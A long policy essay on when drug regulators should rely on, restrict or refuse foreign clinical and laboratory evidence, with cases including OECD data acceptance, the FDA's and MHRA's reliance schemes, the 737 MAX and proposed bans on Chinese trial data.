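HHS (2026) announced Operation TrialBlazer on 22 June 2026. Its main experiment is the Expedited IND Pilot, in which a company prepares its application with a "qualified research institution", such as an academic medical centre or contract research firm. The FDA comments on the animal data, manufacturing and trial plan as each part develops. Companies now generally get one formal meeting to settle all three. Mikhail argues that the current system was built for simpler drugs, and that the FDA loses influence over safety when trials go abroad. On that view, a somewhat lighter American process could bring more trials under American supervision.

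The FDA's expedited IND pilot keeps the agency's review. In *FDA's Expedited IND Pilot Comes Into Focus*, Wicks (2026) explains that the 30-day review period still begins only when the complete application arrives, and that some of the biggest savings may come from starting ethics review and hospital contracts earlier. According to the FDA, applications to join the pilot closed on 30 October 2026. BioCentury's *FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot* (2026) reported that companies should begin filing INDs under it in 2027.

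A second proposal sounds closer to Australia's scheme. In its 2027 budget request, the FDA asked for a "Clinical Trial Notification Pathway" as an alternative to the IND, according to NSCEB, a US commission on biotechnology and national security. The pathway would be optional and rely more on existing preclinical evidence and on alternatives to animal tests. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that, unlike the pilot, it needs an act of Congress. How closely it resembles the Australian scheme will depend on whether Congress lets trials begin without the FDA reviewing any data.

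Even people who share the pilot's aim have criticised it. MRCT Center's *Public Comments submitted to FDA* (2026) warned that it could add complexity, cost and conflicts of interest unless the FDA clearly defines the research institutions' role. Mikhail suggests that an institution could help prepare an application and also run the trial, which would create a conflict by giving it a financial reason to want the trial to proceed. Bollyky thinks the wider plan doesn't do enough about staffing. The FDA's drug and biologics centres have 18 and 16 percent fewer staff than at the start of fiscal year 2025, and a regulator short of reviewers may be slow regardless of its rules.

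Some FDA staff doubt that going abroad saves time. Vijay Kumar, who heads the office that reviews cell and gene therapies, said in May 2026 that starting overseas might prove "counterproductive", Pink Sheet reported. Companies could miss the FDA's newer programmes for speeding up development, and the agency might later question the drug's manufacturing, its toxicology studies or whether the results apply to Americans. American hospitals would also have less experience with the drug when phase 3 began. Companies have reason to take the warning seriously, because Kumar's office would raise those questions. But a quick trial in Shanghai can be worthwhile for a small company that needs human data to attract its next investors, even if it delays American approval.

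## The case for relying only on equivalent systems of oversight

A regulator could judge another country's oversight once and then accept the tests it covers, instead of checking each foreign test separately. If the regulator found the oversight inadequate, it would refuse the country's data or examine them much more closely.

The main argument for relying only on equivalent systems is that local officials can do things a visiting inspector can't. They can return to a hospital every year, talk to staff in the staff's language, and prosecute someone who invents results. They can also stop a dangerous trial before it hurts anyone, including a trial whose results nobody will submit abroad. Since the FDA visits few foreign sites, a good local inspectorate protects it at the hospitals its own inspectors never see.

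Relying only on equivalent systems of oversight is somewhat unfair to individual hospitals, because it excludes excellent ones in badly regulated countries and lets careless ones in well-regulated countries benefit from their neighbours' reputation. Several industries have accepted this unfairness, and some people have proposed mutual recognition for AI evaluations too.

### Laboratory safety tests

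The most developed arrangement of this kind is Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD), which covers the laboratory tests that come before human trials. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly rich countries, has run it since 1981. It applies to pesticides, industrial chemicals, cosmetics, food and feed additives, and human and veterinary medicines. The company with the kidney tablet had to test it in animals before human trials, and if every country insisted on its own tests, laboratories would have to dose more animals to learn the same thing.

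Suppose a laboratory in India gives the tablet to rats, and the company sends the results to Britain. The laboratory must use the OECD's Test Guidelines, which describe how to carry out each test. It must also follow the principles of Good Laboratory Practice (GLP). The OECD's *Good Laboratory Practice and Compliance Monitoring* describes these as quality standards for managing test facilities and for performing and reporting studies. An Indian government programme monitors whether laboratories comply. Every ten years, inspectors from other countries visit and evaluate that programme, and a working group of officials discusses their findings. As long as the programme passes, Britain has to accept the rat data.

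The OECD's 1981 decision legally requires members to accept qualifying data when they assess a chemical. Decisions of the OECD's governing council bind every member that doesn't abstain when the council adopts them. A company whose study is refused can complain to the OECD's secretariat. A country with good reason to doubt a particular laboratory can ask the authorities in the laboratory's country for information about it.

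The duty also has limits. According to the OECD, countries have to accept data only from places whose monitoring programmes have passed an evaluation, and some OECD members haven't had one. Even then, they have to accept data only on the kinds of product that the programme monitors. In 2021, for example, Argentina's full membership of the system covered only some product types.

Above all, countries have to accept the data but not the conclusions. An OECD task force considered accepting decisions on new chemicals as well, but its members gave up the idea, according to a blog post by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, summarised in Mondaq's *EDF Blog Item States Country-Specific Exposure, Use Patterns, And Regulatory Requirements Matter* (2026). The risk from a chemical depends on who uses it and what protects them, and both vary between countries.

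Countries outside the OECD have been able to join its system for mutual acceptance of data since 1997. A newcomer starts as a provisional member, which must accept other members' data although they don't have to accept its own. It sets up a monitoring programme, and its officials attend meetings and observe evaluations in other countries. Three experts then inspect the programme, and if the working group is satisfied, the council can invite the country to become a full member. The imbalance in provisional membership gives newcomers a strong reason to complete the process. Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand have become full members, but China has not.

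The OECD puts the net saving at about €309 million a year. Around two-thirds of the gross saving comes from pesticides, where testing one new active ingredient costs a company about €21.5 million. The programme costs about €8 million a year. The estimate depends on how much test data a second country would refuse if the system didn't exist. Based on industry surveys, the OECD assumed 30 percent for industrial chemicals and 35 percent for new pesticides and biocides, such as disinfectants. If the true shares were half as large, the net saving would presumably be nearer €150 million, still many times the programme's cost. The OECD's estimate leaves out medicines and the value of getting products to market sooner, so it may well be too low. But it measures only the savings from tests that companies avoided, not the accuracy of the tests they relied on.

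Regulators can use the Mutual Acceptance of Data (MAD) system to keep evidence out, as Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does. Its guidance *Common issues* (2026) requires companies applying to run a trial in Britain to have done their pivotal animal and laboratory safety studies in a MAD country, or to explain why the studies are good enough anyway. Britain also has a faster route that builds on approvals of the trial elsewhere, but *Inclusion and exclusion criteria for automatic authorisation* (2026) excludes drugs whose pivotal toxicology studies took place outside MAD countries. A company relying on a flawless pivotal toxicology study from a Chinese laboratory could therefore have to justify using it and still be barred from the faster route.

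In November 2026 the MHRA said it may consider evidence from outside the system case by case, for example for a first trial in patients with advanced cancer who have few other options, as EconoTimes' *MHRA May Review Non-OECD Non-Clinical Data in Individual Trial Applications* reported. The agency will also inspect laboratories that often appear in British applications, so that it can check for itself where it can't rely on the system.

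Laboratory tests are probably the easiest case for equivalence, because a guideline can specify the dose, the number of rats and the organs to examine, and the results don't depend on the country's hospitals. Clinical trials are harder to standardise because they involve consent, medical judgement and patients who miss appointments. The GCP guideline for trials also comes with no comparable duty to accept data and no scheduled evaluation of each country's inspectors.

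### Drug factories

The United States and the European Union have a narrower arrangement for medicine factories. Each can use the other's inspection reports instead of sending its own inspectors, but keeps the right to inspect. Mark Abdoo, the FDA's head of global policy, cited this agreement and similar ones with Switzerland and the United Kingdom in a May 2026 speech, *Remarks for Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS) Annual Meeting Plenary*. He called reliance a disciplined way to direct resources to the greatest risks, and "not a shortcut".

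The US and the EU took a long time to set up a system for relying on each other's inspections. They signed a first agreement in 1998 but never fully carried it out. Under the later version, the FDA assessed each EU member state's inspectorate separately, because national authorities do the inspecting. It recognised the first eight in late 2017 and the last in July 2019. An inspectorate had to be capable of doing inspections that met the other side's needs, but its rules didn't have to be identical.

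These agreements don't cover inspections of clinical trials, where an inspector's mistakes would be harder to catch later. A factory keeps making tablets for years, so if a European inspector misses something, an American one can inspect the same production line. Once a trial is over, the records may be all that is left to inspect.

### Relying on another regulator's approval

Since January 2024 the MHRA has also relied on other regulators' decisions to approve medicines, through its *International Recognition Procedure*. A company can use it if one of seven trusted authorities has already approved the same product. *MHRA's new International Recognition Procedure (IRP)*, a 2023 summary by the British drug industry's trade body, the ABPI, lists these as the European Commission and the regulators of Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Switzerland and the United States.

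The MHRA reads the other regulator's work before it decides. It requires the foreign authority's complete assessment, with only personal information blacked out, and can reject an application that isn't robust enough. The shorter of its two routes takes 60 days and is open to medicines the foreign authority approved in the previous two years, according to PDA's *Understanding the UK’s International Recognition Procedure*. The other takes 110 days and covers approvals up to ten years old. RAPS reported that some recent approvals also go through the longer route, including drugs that work in an entirely new way and drugs whose main trials had no comparison group. An ordinary British review can take 210 days.

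This is sensible because a foreign reviewer's judgement matters more when the evidence is thin. The MHRA doesn't treat its seven partners alike either. According to Citeline's *UK's International Recognition Procedure*, the head of the procedure said companies relying on a European approval could expect a decision in 60 days, while others might wait longer.

Brazil and India are full members of the OECD's system, so Britain must accept their qualifying rat studies, but neither country's drug regulator is on the MHRA's list of seven. India's could be added. In July 2026 the MHRA's chief executive said the agency was working to make it easier for medicines approved in Britain to win approval in India and the United States, and vice versa (Krol, 2026, *MHRA aiming for closer medicines regulatory ties with India and United States*).

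A regulator with few staff may do hardly any review if it doesn't rely on another regulator. Abdoo described a "one-way" model in which such regulators use the FDA's evaluation of a product, but the FDA doesn't use theirs. They need only choose a regulator better than themselves and don't have to show that their own system is equivalent.

### When American and European inspectors visited the same trials

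Relying only on equivalent systems requires a way to tell which systems are equivalent. For clinical trials, the best direct evidence comes from two studies in which staff of the FDA and its European counterpart, the EMA, compared their own agencies' inspections.

For the first, Sellers, Mihaescu and colleagues (2022), in *Descriptive Analysis of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Findings*, found 49 cases between 2009 and 2015 in which a company had sent both agencies the same trial data and both had inspected the same place. These came from 31 applications and covered 26 investigators' sites and 23 sponsors or contract research firms. The researchers sorted the inspectors' findings into broad areas, such as whether the hospital had followed the protocol. For each area, they took the places where at least one agency had found a problem and calculated how often both had.

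At the investigators' sites, agreement ranged from 88 percent on following the protocol to 43 percent on handling the study drug. At the sponsors and research firms, it ranged from 89 percent on managing the trial to 55 percent on the study drug. Sellers and colleagues concluded that the findings were comparable and that the agencies should keep working together.

Those percentages overstate how closely the agencies agreed. Two inspectors counted as agreeing if both found any fault in the same area, even if one found a missing signature and the other an ineligible patient. And when both agencies find faults almost everywhere, they will agree most of the time by chance. The FDA found problems with following the protocol at 23 of the 26 investigators' sites, and the EMA at 24. If each agency's findings had been spread across those sites at random, the agencies would still have agreed about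 82 percent of the time. The last column below gives this chance rate for each area.

| Area, at 26 investigators' sites | Both found faults | Only FDA | Only EMA | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following the protocol | 22 | 1 | 2 | 88% | 82% |
| Documentation | 17 | 0 | 8 | 68% | 64% |
| Protecting participants | 11 | 5 | 3 | 58% | 40% |
| Handling the study drug | 10 | 4 | 9 | 43% | 45% |

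The agencies agreed much more often than chance would predict only on protecting participants, and with 26 sites even that could be a fluke. On the study drug, they did no better than chance. A high percentage of agreement here is therefore weak evidence that one agency's inspection can stand in for the other's. These results don't mean that the inspectors were bad at their jobs, since they may have read different patients' records, and the number of inspectors and the hours they spent could differ too.

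The EMA also recorded nearly twice as many findings than the FDA did, 620 against 335, even after the researchers had removed areas where the agencies' rules or duties were known to differ. Some of the remaining gap came from European requirements with no American counterpart, such as tracking document versions. More worryingly, only the EMA reported that one hospital had enrolled a patient who didn't qualify for the trial, and only the FDA reported poor consent procedures for two participants at another site.

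The inspections were also not all independent. In the companion study, *Comparison of Good Clinical Practice Inspection Processes for Marketing Applications*, Ayalew, Ning and colleagues (2022) counted 43 shared sites, slightly fewer than in the first study. The two agencies inspected 15 of these sites together and shared documents during the inspections, which probably raised the rate of agreement.

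Ayalew and colleagues covered 433 inspections in 47 countries and found that the FDA and the EMA worked at a similar pace. The FDA typically finished its inspection report 232 days after receiving an application, and the EMA after 204. The FDA usually visited four investigators per application and the EMA two. For about half of the 55 applications, the agencies had no site in common. This gives them a good reason to swap reports, because together they see more sites than either would alone, which helps even if their inspectors notice different things.

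Both studies compared American and European inspectors at the same hospitals, many of them in other parts of the world. They didn't compare the two systems of oversight as a whole, so the results can't show whether a hospital in Ohio is as well supervised as one in Poland. Both agencies were also rich and had been meeting regularly to compare methods, so a regulator can learn little from the studies about whether to trust a much poorer or much less independent inspectorate.

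### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators rely heavily on one another, and their worst recent failure, the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how a well-founded judgement of equivalence can go wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies Boeing's designs, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) certifies Airbus's. Under a US-EU agreement, each agency accepts most of the other's work and does a limited review itself. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated the certificate later that month.

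Two of the aircraft then crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a false reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, as American law allowed. During development Boeing made MCAS considerably more powerful. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing hadn't sent the FAA any certification documents describing the change, and that key FAA engineers didn't know about it. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities had concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. European officials who thought they were relying on the FAA's judgment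 of MCAS were therefore relying on Boeing's.

After the second crash, other countries stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and EASA on 12 March, a day before the FAA did. EASA then refused to leave approval of the redesign to the FAA. It reviewed the flight controls more broadly than the MCAS fix required, and its own pilots took part in test flights. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020. EASA followed in January 2021 with some conditions of its own, such as allowing pilots to silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker. It also got Boeing to agree to add a further safeguard against bad sensor readings, starting with the later MAX 10.

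EASA kept the agreement with the United States but said it would involve itself more in American projects, especially in the parts of a design that matter most for safety. This seems reasonable, because reviewing every part of every Boeing aircraft would be expensive and add little, but a second team examining new flight-control software closely might catch what the first one missed. A closer European review in 2017 might well have missed MCAS, though, since EASA would also have started from Boeing's documents.

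### When a trusted system changes

In 2017 the FAA was, on paper, the same authority that European regulators had trusted for years. The law and the agreement were in place, but a European official could not have learned from either how little FAA engineers knew about one piece of software. A judgement of equivalence depends heavily on things that are easy to see from abroad, such as statutes, procedures and organisation charts. These can stay the same while staff leave or start deferring to the companies they supervise.

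The OECD's evaluations are ten years apart, and a regulator can change in far less time, as the FDA did when it recently lost staff. Standards can also change. Abdoo said in the same speech that the FDA's commissioner wanted to approve drugs based on one pivotal trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two pivotal trials. That may be a good policy, but a country that relies on American approvals would adopt it without deciding to. The MHRA at least has a chance to notice such a change, because it reads the full assessment.

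Outside bodies can do some of the monitoring. The World Health Organization designates regulators whose systems meet its standards, and the MHRA received that status in its 2025–26 financial year. But withdrawing recognition is awkward, and officials have reasons to put it off. Recognition agreements exist partly to help trade, and telling an ally that its inspectors are no longer good enough could hurt exporters on both sides.

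A regulator can guard against this by continuing to inspect a few randomly chosen sites in the countries it trusts and comparing its findings with the local inspectors'. The two inspections would have to be separate, since inspectors who work together tend to see the same things. By Ayalew's count, the FDA and the EMA separately inspected 28 sites in a little over six years, which is too few to reveal anything but a large decline.

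## The case for refusing some foreign evidence outright

Some people think regulators should refuse certain foreign evidence without weighing it, for two separate reasons. First, some governments suppress bad news so thoroughly that nobody abroad can tell whether the evidence is complete. Second, a regulator shouldn't use results that researchers got by wronging people, even if the numbers are right. Either problem can occur without the other, since a hospital could record a coerced trial accurately, or treat its volunteers well but hide that one of them died.

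### Three deaths and a letter to the FDA

On 20 August 2026, two House Republicans, John Moolenaar and Ben Cline, wrote to the FDA's acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, about three patients who had died in Chinese trials. Moolenaar chairs the House Select Committee on China.

BioSpace's *Lawmakers urge FDA to enact new China policies* and Caixin Global report the deaths of two children who received gene-editing therapies. In May 2025, a Shanghai hospital gave a six-year-old girl with a very rare developmental disorder a gene-editing therapy aimed at the brain, in a study her parents had paid for. She died seven days later. Moolenaar and Cline wrote that the researchers concealed her death and then published their findings without mentioning it. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy died in August 2025 after receiving a gene-editing therapy from HuidaGene. The company acknowledged his death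 a year later, after an investigation by the news site STAT. HuidaGene says it had submitted its full findings for peer review in January.

The third patient, a middle-aged man with scleroderma, died in March 2026 after receiving a RiboX Therapeutics treatment that makes the body produce altered immune cells. The company disclosed his death on 9 August. By then, according to the two representatives, the FDA had reportedly cleared the therapy for US trials.

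The FDA may still have known about that death. A company filing an IND has to summarise earlier human experience with the drug, including relevant experience abroad. Moolenaar and Cline complained only that RiboX hadn't reported the death publicly. Chinese rules at the time required researchers to report deaths to ethics committees and regulators, but not to the public.

The representatives asked the FDA to decline Chinese data in investigational new drug and marketing applications unless the agency had audited the trial site in person during the twelve months before the company applied. They also asked it to assess how far American drug development and approvals rely on Chinese trials, and to publish the results.

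The first request would in practice be close to a ban, although it sounds like a stricter version of the FDA's existing policy of accepting what it can verify. The FDA inspected 46 trial sites in China between fiscal year 2012 and March 2023, or about four a year, while China registered more than 5,000 trials in 2025. The FDA also normally chooses which sites to inspect after an application arrives. Under the proposal, a company would need an inspection before it could apply, so the FDA would in effect decide who could apply when it chose where to send its few inspectors.

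The second request is easier to defend. It would not deprive any patient of a treatment, and nobody can judge how disruptive a ban would be without knowing how many American drugs depend on Chinese data.

China had also changed its rules before the letter. Since 1 May 2026, investigator-initiated trials of cell therapies and gene editing have had to follow strict filing procedures and disclose information publicly, with heavy penalties for breaches. People in the industry told Caixin Global that most advanced trials of this kind had stopped. Of the 93 studies registered by August, none involved gene editing. The new rules are a serious response to the kind of trial in which the three patients died. But anyone who doesn't trust the Chinese government to reveal deaths will also doubt that it will punish hospitals for hiding them.

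The letter has no legal force. In its September 2026 statement, the FDA promised more foreign inspections but didn't adopt the twelve-month condition. Diamantas also no longer runs the agency. Gardner (2026), in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*, reported on 1 December that Brenner was taking over.

### The House committee's proposed ban

At the end of April 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to fund the FDA for the next fiscal year. The accompanying report included language to stop the FDA from "accepting, reviewing, or considering" clinical data from sites in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in support of an investigational new drug application, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *House committee report signals limits on foreign clinical data*. The ban would start a year after the bill became law. The committee argued that American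 officials can't verify that Chinese sites keep patients safe, respect human rights and operate free from state interference, and that trials there risk giving scientific knowledge to an adversary.

This language would not bind the FDA even if Congress passed the bill, because it appears in the report and not in the bill. Report language creates no new legal obligations, as Maynard Nexsen's *FY2027 Appropriations Committee Report (H.R. 8646)* (2026) explains, although agencies take it seriously because the same committee sets their budgets. NSCEB's *Biotech in the FY27 Appropriations Process* wrongly describes it as having the weight of law once a bill leaves committee. The bill itself, which could become law, includes $10 million for pilots to increase unannounced foreign inspections.

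According to Caixin Global, the House passed the bill in June, and in August it was waiting for the Senate. BioCentury's *Proposed ban on China clinical trial data reflects deep concerns in Washington* (2026) had predicted that the report language probably wouldn't survive to enactment. On 23 November Moolenaar's committee, the House Select Committee on China, published a report that recommends restricting the FDA's acceptance of Chinese trial data (*Select Committee Releases Prescription America*, 2026), which suggests that no ban was in force by then.

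The proposed ban also has an odd scope, because it covers INDs but not applications to sell a drug. A company couldn't use a small Chinese trial to begin research in America but could still use a large one to win approval, when false data would put far more patients at risk. That makes more sense if the aim is to bring early research home than if it is to protect patients from bad evidence. In the same report, the committee tells the FDA to develop a pilot of an Australian-style notification system, so it evidently objects to particular governments rather than to trials that start without a regulator's review.

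A more serious problem is that the rule could exclude evidence of harm. Hogan Lovells points out that the committee didn't mention the FDA's existing requirement that companies summarise human experience abroad. Suppose the kidney tablet had killed two patients in Chengdu and the company then applied to test it in Chicago. An official who couldn't review or consider Chinese data might have to ignore the best available reason to stop the trial. A rule meant to protect patients shouldn't depend on the argument that deaths aren't data "in support of" an application. The FDA's current rule is better because the agency examines safety data even from foreign trials that it won't count in a drug's favour.

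### Does distrust of a government justify a national ban?

The best argument for judging a country's trial evidence as a whole is that hidden deaths usually come to light through journalists, courts and staff who feel free to talk, and a government can silence all of these nationwide. Moolenaar and Cline noted that families in China took personal risks to speak to the press. The three deaths Moolenaar and Cline wrote about are unlikely to be the only ones. Even perfect records at one hospital wouldn't reveal an earlier, unreported trial of the same drug elsewhere.

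This is a good reason to demand more from sponsors of Chinese trials than from sponsors of Danish ones, but it doesn't justify a ban, because trials within China differ in how easily somebody can hide a death. All three patients were in investigator-initiated trials, which at the time had weaker supervision than trials run by companies seeking approval. A regulator could refuse early data from any such trial unless the hospital had registered it publicly before treating the first patient and an independent safety committee based abroad had direct access to reports of serious injuries. These conditions would make it much harder for a sponsor to hide a death.

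A ban could also leave the regulator knowing less. A company that can't use Chinese results in an application might still run a trial there to see whether its drug works, then repeat only the successful part elsewhere. The company would still have learned from the Chinese patients, but it would have less reason to keep the records or let anyone see them.

The committee's choice of countries doesn't match the argument very well either. It took the four names from a definition in American defence law, not from any assessment of clinical research. If censorship is the problem, the list should include other countries that tightly control the press, and a country should be able to leave the list by becoming more open.

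The harm would fall mostly on drugs from China. The country's share of the world's drug-development programmes rose from 8 percent in 2015 to 32 percent in 2024, according to a *JAMA* study cited by Worst Pills, Best Pills. In the first half of 2026, Chinese companies licensed out innovative drugs in deals worth roughly $110 billion. The BioSpace opinion article *FDA must ensure American patients can access new and experimental drugs* favours fixing specific problems, such as gaps in inspection, and warns that the American industry can't end its dependence on China on a crisis timetable. Companies could save some Chinese drugs by repeating the early trials elsewhere, but patients would wait longer for the good ones. Hogan Lovells thinks the year's delay before the ban could push companies to hurry their Chinese trials and file before the deadline, which is the opposite of what the committee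 wants.

Refusing all trial data from a country would make sense if its government kept inspectors out of every hospital or punished people for reporting deaths to foreign regulators. That might be right for North Korea. For China, where the FDA has inspected some sites and not others, the same reasoning supports refusing data from the sites it can't check.

### Accurate results from trials that wronged people

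If doctors forced patients to take part in a trial, a regulator might refuse the results even if they are complete and correct. The reasons for refusing are to avoid complicity in the coercion, to deter others from doing the same, and to respect the participants.

The argument from complicity is that a regulator who uses the results helps the wrongdoer profit. If the kidney tablet's owner coerces patients to win American approval, and the FDA grants it, the FDA has given the company the reward it sought. Moolenaar and Cline made a similar argument when they wrote that the United States should refuse such data, just as it refuses goods made with forced labour.

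This argument is strongest when someone ran the trial for the regulator's benefit. It is weaker when a hospital wronged its patients for its own reasons and the results turned up years later, because using them then gives the hospital nothing. The comparison with goods is also imperfect, because an importer who turns away a shirt can buy another, while a regulator that refuses the only evidence about a side effect may have nothing to replace it with.

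Courts in some countries exclude evidence that the police obtained illegally, partly to remove the incentive to obtain it. A regulator can likewise protect future patients by refusing data from unethical trials, which reduces the incentive to run them. This works only if sponsors know in advance which practices will lead to refusal. The regulator must also treat good and bad trials differently, because a hospital that spends time and money on proper consent gains nothing from it if the regulator refuses everything from its country. A ban on all data from a country might instead push its government to reform, but only if officials there believed that reform would end the ban.

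Respect for participants is the hardest argument to assess. Using the results can seem to treat what happened to them as acceptable because it produced knowledge. In 1988 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) barred a study of phosgene, an industrial gas, from using data from Nazi experiments on prisoners after scientists at the agency objected. Many people feel that some research is too horrible to cite as if it were ordinary science.

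But refusing the results can also harm the participants, because whatever they suffered then helps nobody. Some would want their results destroyed, while others would want them used to protect future patients, and a regulator rarely knows which. The Chinese cases offer a clue, because the families who spoke to journalists were trying to make the deaths known. A regulator that ignored those deaths out of respect for the patients would be working against the people closest to them.

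Refusal can harm other patients too. If a coerced trial shows convincingly that a drug prevents kidney failure, a repeat trial might leave half its patients without a treatment that probably works. Doctors may find it hard to justify asking anyone to join. People who put deterrence first can reply that accepting the results might encourage another coerced trial, which would harm more people. Which harm is greater depends on how much the refusal would change sponsors' behaviour in each case.

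### The EPA's rule on pesticide studies

The EPA has turned these arguments into a detailed rule. Companies sometimes give people small doses of a pesticide to find out how much is safe, and the results can lead to a looser or tighter limit than animal tests would. According to the EPA's *Protections for Subjects in Human Research with Pesticides*, the agency restricted its use of such studies in 2006 and strengthened the rule in 2013 after settling with the Natural Resources Defense Council and other groups that had challenged it.

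*Prohibitions applying to all research subject to this subpart*, on eCFR, bars the EPA from relying on any study that intentionally exposed pregnant women, nursing women or children, even if the study was scientifically excellent. For other adults, the standard depends on when the study began and which rules covered it. The full text on CustomsMobile bars the EPA from relying on an older study if clear and convincing evidence shows that it was fundamentally unethical, for instance because the researchers didn't obtain informed consent. It also bars reliance on older studies that fell short of the ethical standards of their time in a way that put participants at greater risk or impaired their consent.

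The EPA can use an older study unless someone shows that it was unethical, but the burden of proof is reversed for studies that began after 7 April 2006 and were subject to federal rules on human research. The agency can use one of these, from any country, only if it finds that the researchers substantially complied with those rules or, if they worked abroad, followed procedures at least as protective.

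The only exception allows the EPA to use an unacceptable study if the data are crucial to a decision that would restrict a substance more tightly, and protect public health better, than it could otherwise justify. The agency must first consult its Human Studies Review Board, an independent panel, and invite public comment. It must also publish its reasons and describe what was wrong with the research.

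This is a clever compromise because a company has little reason to run an unethical study if it can't use the results to sell more pesticide. If such a study does reveal a danger, the public still gets the warning.

The EPA's approach would fit medicines less well. When the EPA refuses a study that suggests a pesticide is safe, it can fall back on animal data and a cautious limit, and most of the burden falls on the company. When the FDA refuses a study that shows a drug works, the burden may fall on sick people. The FDA could still copy half of the EPA's approach by always considering evidence of harm from trials that wronged their participants, and decide case by case whether to accept evidence of benefit from them.

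### Cosmetics tested on animals abroad

The European Union excludes some evidence from animal testing on ethical grounds. Its cosmetics regulation prohibits the sale of products whose ingredients have been tested on animals "in order to meet the requirements of this Regulation". The European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients, a trade association, asked the English High Court whether the ban covered tests that companies had done outside the EU to satisfy other countries' laws. The High Court referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 21 September 2016 in case C-592/14.

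The Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law may bar a cosmetic whose ingredients were tested on animals outside the EU if the company uses the results to prove that the product is safe for the European market (*EU law protects the EU market from cosmetic products*, 2016). According to EUbusiness, the judges reasoned that companies could otherwise avoid the ban by testing in other countries, which would seriously compromise the aim of promoting alternatives to animal testing.

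Under the ruling, a company that tests a face cream on rabbits to sell it in another country can still sell it in Europe, provided it proves the cream's safety there without relying on that test. The company gains nothing in Europe from the test, but it isn't punished for obeying foreign law. The deterrent is only partial, because companies must still test on rabbits to sell in a country that requires it.

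Nobody in the case had to show that the foreign laboratories were careless. The EU excludes the results because of how researchers obtained them, and would do the same if the laboratory were in Switzerland. The case therefore supports refusing evidence because of the method used, not the country it comes from. The stakes are also lower than with medicines, since going without a new face cream does Europeans little harm.

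### Xinjiang and military hospitals

The strongest case for refusing evidence from a whole place concerns Xinjiang, the region in north-western China where the government has detained and persecuted Uyghurs and other minorities. In a letter to the FDA, the House Select Committee on China (2024) and two members of the House health subcommittee argued that companies there have no way to check that patients take part voluntarily. Companies could therefore be unintentionally profiting from trials that people were forced to join.

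Many large companies have run trials in Xinjiang or at Chinese military hospitals. Pfizer sponsored at least six trials that included hospitals in Xinjiang and 43 that included military hospitals, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Pfizer Conducted Clinical Trials at Chinese Military Hospitals* (2026). The committee also counted at least 31 Merck trials in Xinjiang and 40 at military hospitals, out of the company's 224 studies in China since 2005, according to The Straits Times' *US House committee opens investigation into Merck, AbbVie China drug trials*. Fierce Biotech's *As US lawmakers increase scrutiny of Chinese trials* found that other American and European companies appeared to have run trials in Xinjiang too.

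The committee told the companies it had no evidence that they had done anything illegal or wrong. Merck said it follows global guidelines, and the Chinese embassy said there was "nothing credible" in the committee's actions. BioCentury's *Thin evidence underpins Congress' probe of China trial consent* (2026) noted that the committee's ethical concerns aren't unique to China.

The lack of proven cases matters less in Xinjiang than elsewhere. Someone who fears detention can't safely tell a monitor that they were pressured, and the select committee says Chinese officials have impeded FDA inspections in the region. If the FDA waited for proof of coercion, it would probably never get it. The EPA's standard for newer studies suits this situation because the regulator refuses the data unless it has good reason to think that consent was real. American trade law already takes this approach to goods.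 Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act of 2021, customs officials presume that anything from Xinjiang involved forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. Moolenaar and Cline cited this law to support their demand, which covered all of China, but the law's geographic presumption applies only to Xinjiang.

Regulators would usually lose little by refusing data from Xinjiang. Suppose 15 of a trial's 1,000 patients enrolled at a hospital there. If the FDA reran the analysis without them, the margin of error would typically grow by less than 1 percent, and the agency could still review any injuries those patients suffered. The people most harmed by a refusal might be those in Xinjiang who want an experimental treatment but can no longer get it because companies have left.

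The committee's main worry about trials in military hospitals is that they could give China's armed forces valuable technology or help their research. That may be a good reason to forbid American companies from working with these hospitals, but it doesn't affect whether a migraine drug works or whether the patients agreed to take it. Consent could still be a problem if the participants were soldiers whose superiors had told them to volunteer. The FDA can also refuse data from any hospital, military or civilian, that won't admit its inspectors.

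Pressure on companies has already had some effect. Five large American drugmakers have said they will not start new trials at Chinese military hospitals, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation* (2026). Four of them will also stop running trials in Xinjiang, but AbbVie will not, according to a committee post quoted in RedState's *Four Drug Giants Dump China's Xinjiang Trials, but AbbVie Isn't Following Suit* (2026). The companies did this without a legal ban on the data, which suggests sponsors respond quickly when a particular place becomes a liability. The committee now wants the FDA to refuse data from Chinese military hospitals and from sites in Xinjiang, and lists this separately from its proposal to restrict Chinese data in general.

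It is right to keep the two apart. What happens in Xinjiang does not wrong a cancer patient in Shanghai who understood a trial and chose to join it. If the FDA refused that patient's results on ethical grounds, it would discard a contribution the patient made freely and give hospitals no credit for obtaining consent properly.

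## The case for requiring proof that results apply at home

Even an honest, well-run trial may not show how useful a treatment would be in another country. Suppose the kidney tablet's owner ran a trial in Shanghai with perfect records and patients who joined freely. American patients might be heavier or have a milder form of the disease, and American doctors might already prescribe something better than the treatment the trial used for comparison. Regulators call this the problem of applicability.

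Some people therefore think a company should have to show that its results apply at home. Their argument covers a trial in Denmark as well as one in China, because it doesn't depend on distrusting anybody. And unlike a ban, the requirement leaves the company a way to get its drug approved.

### The arithmetic

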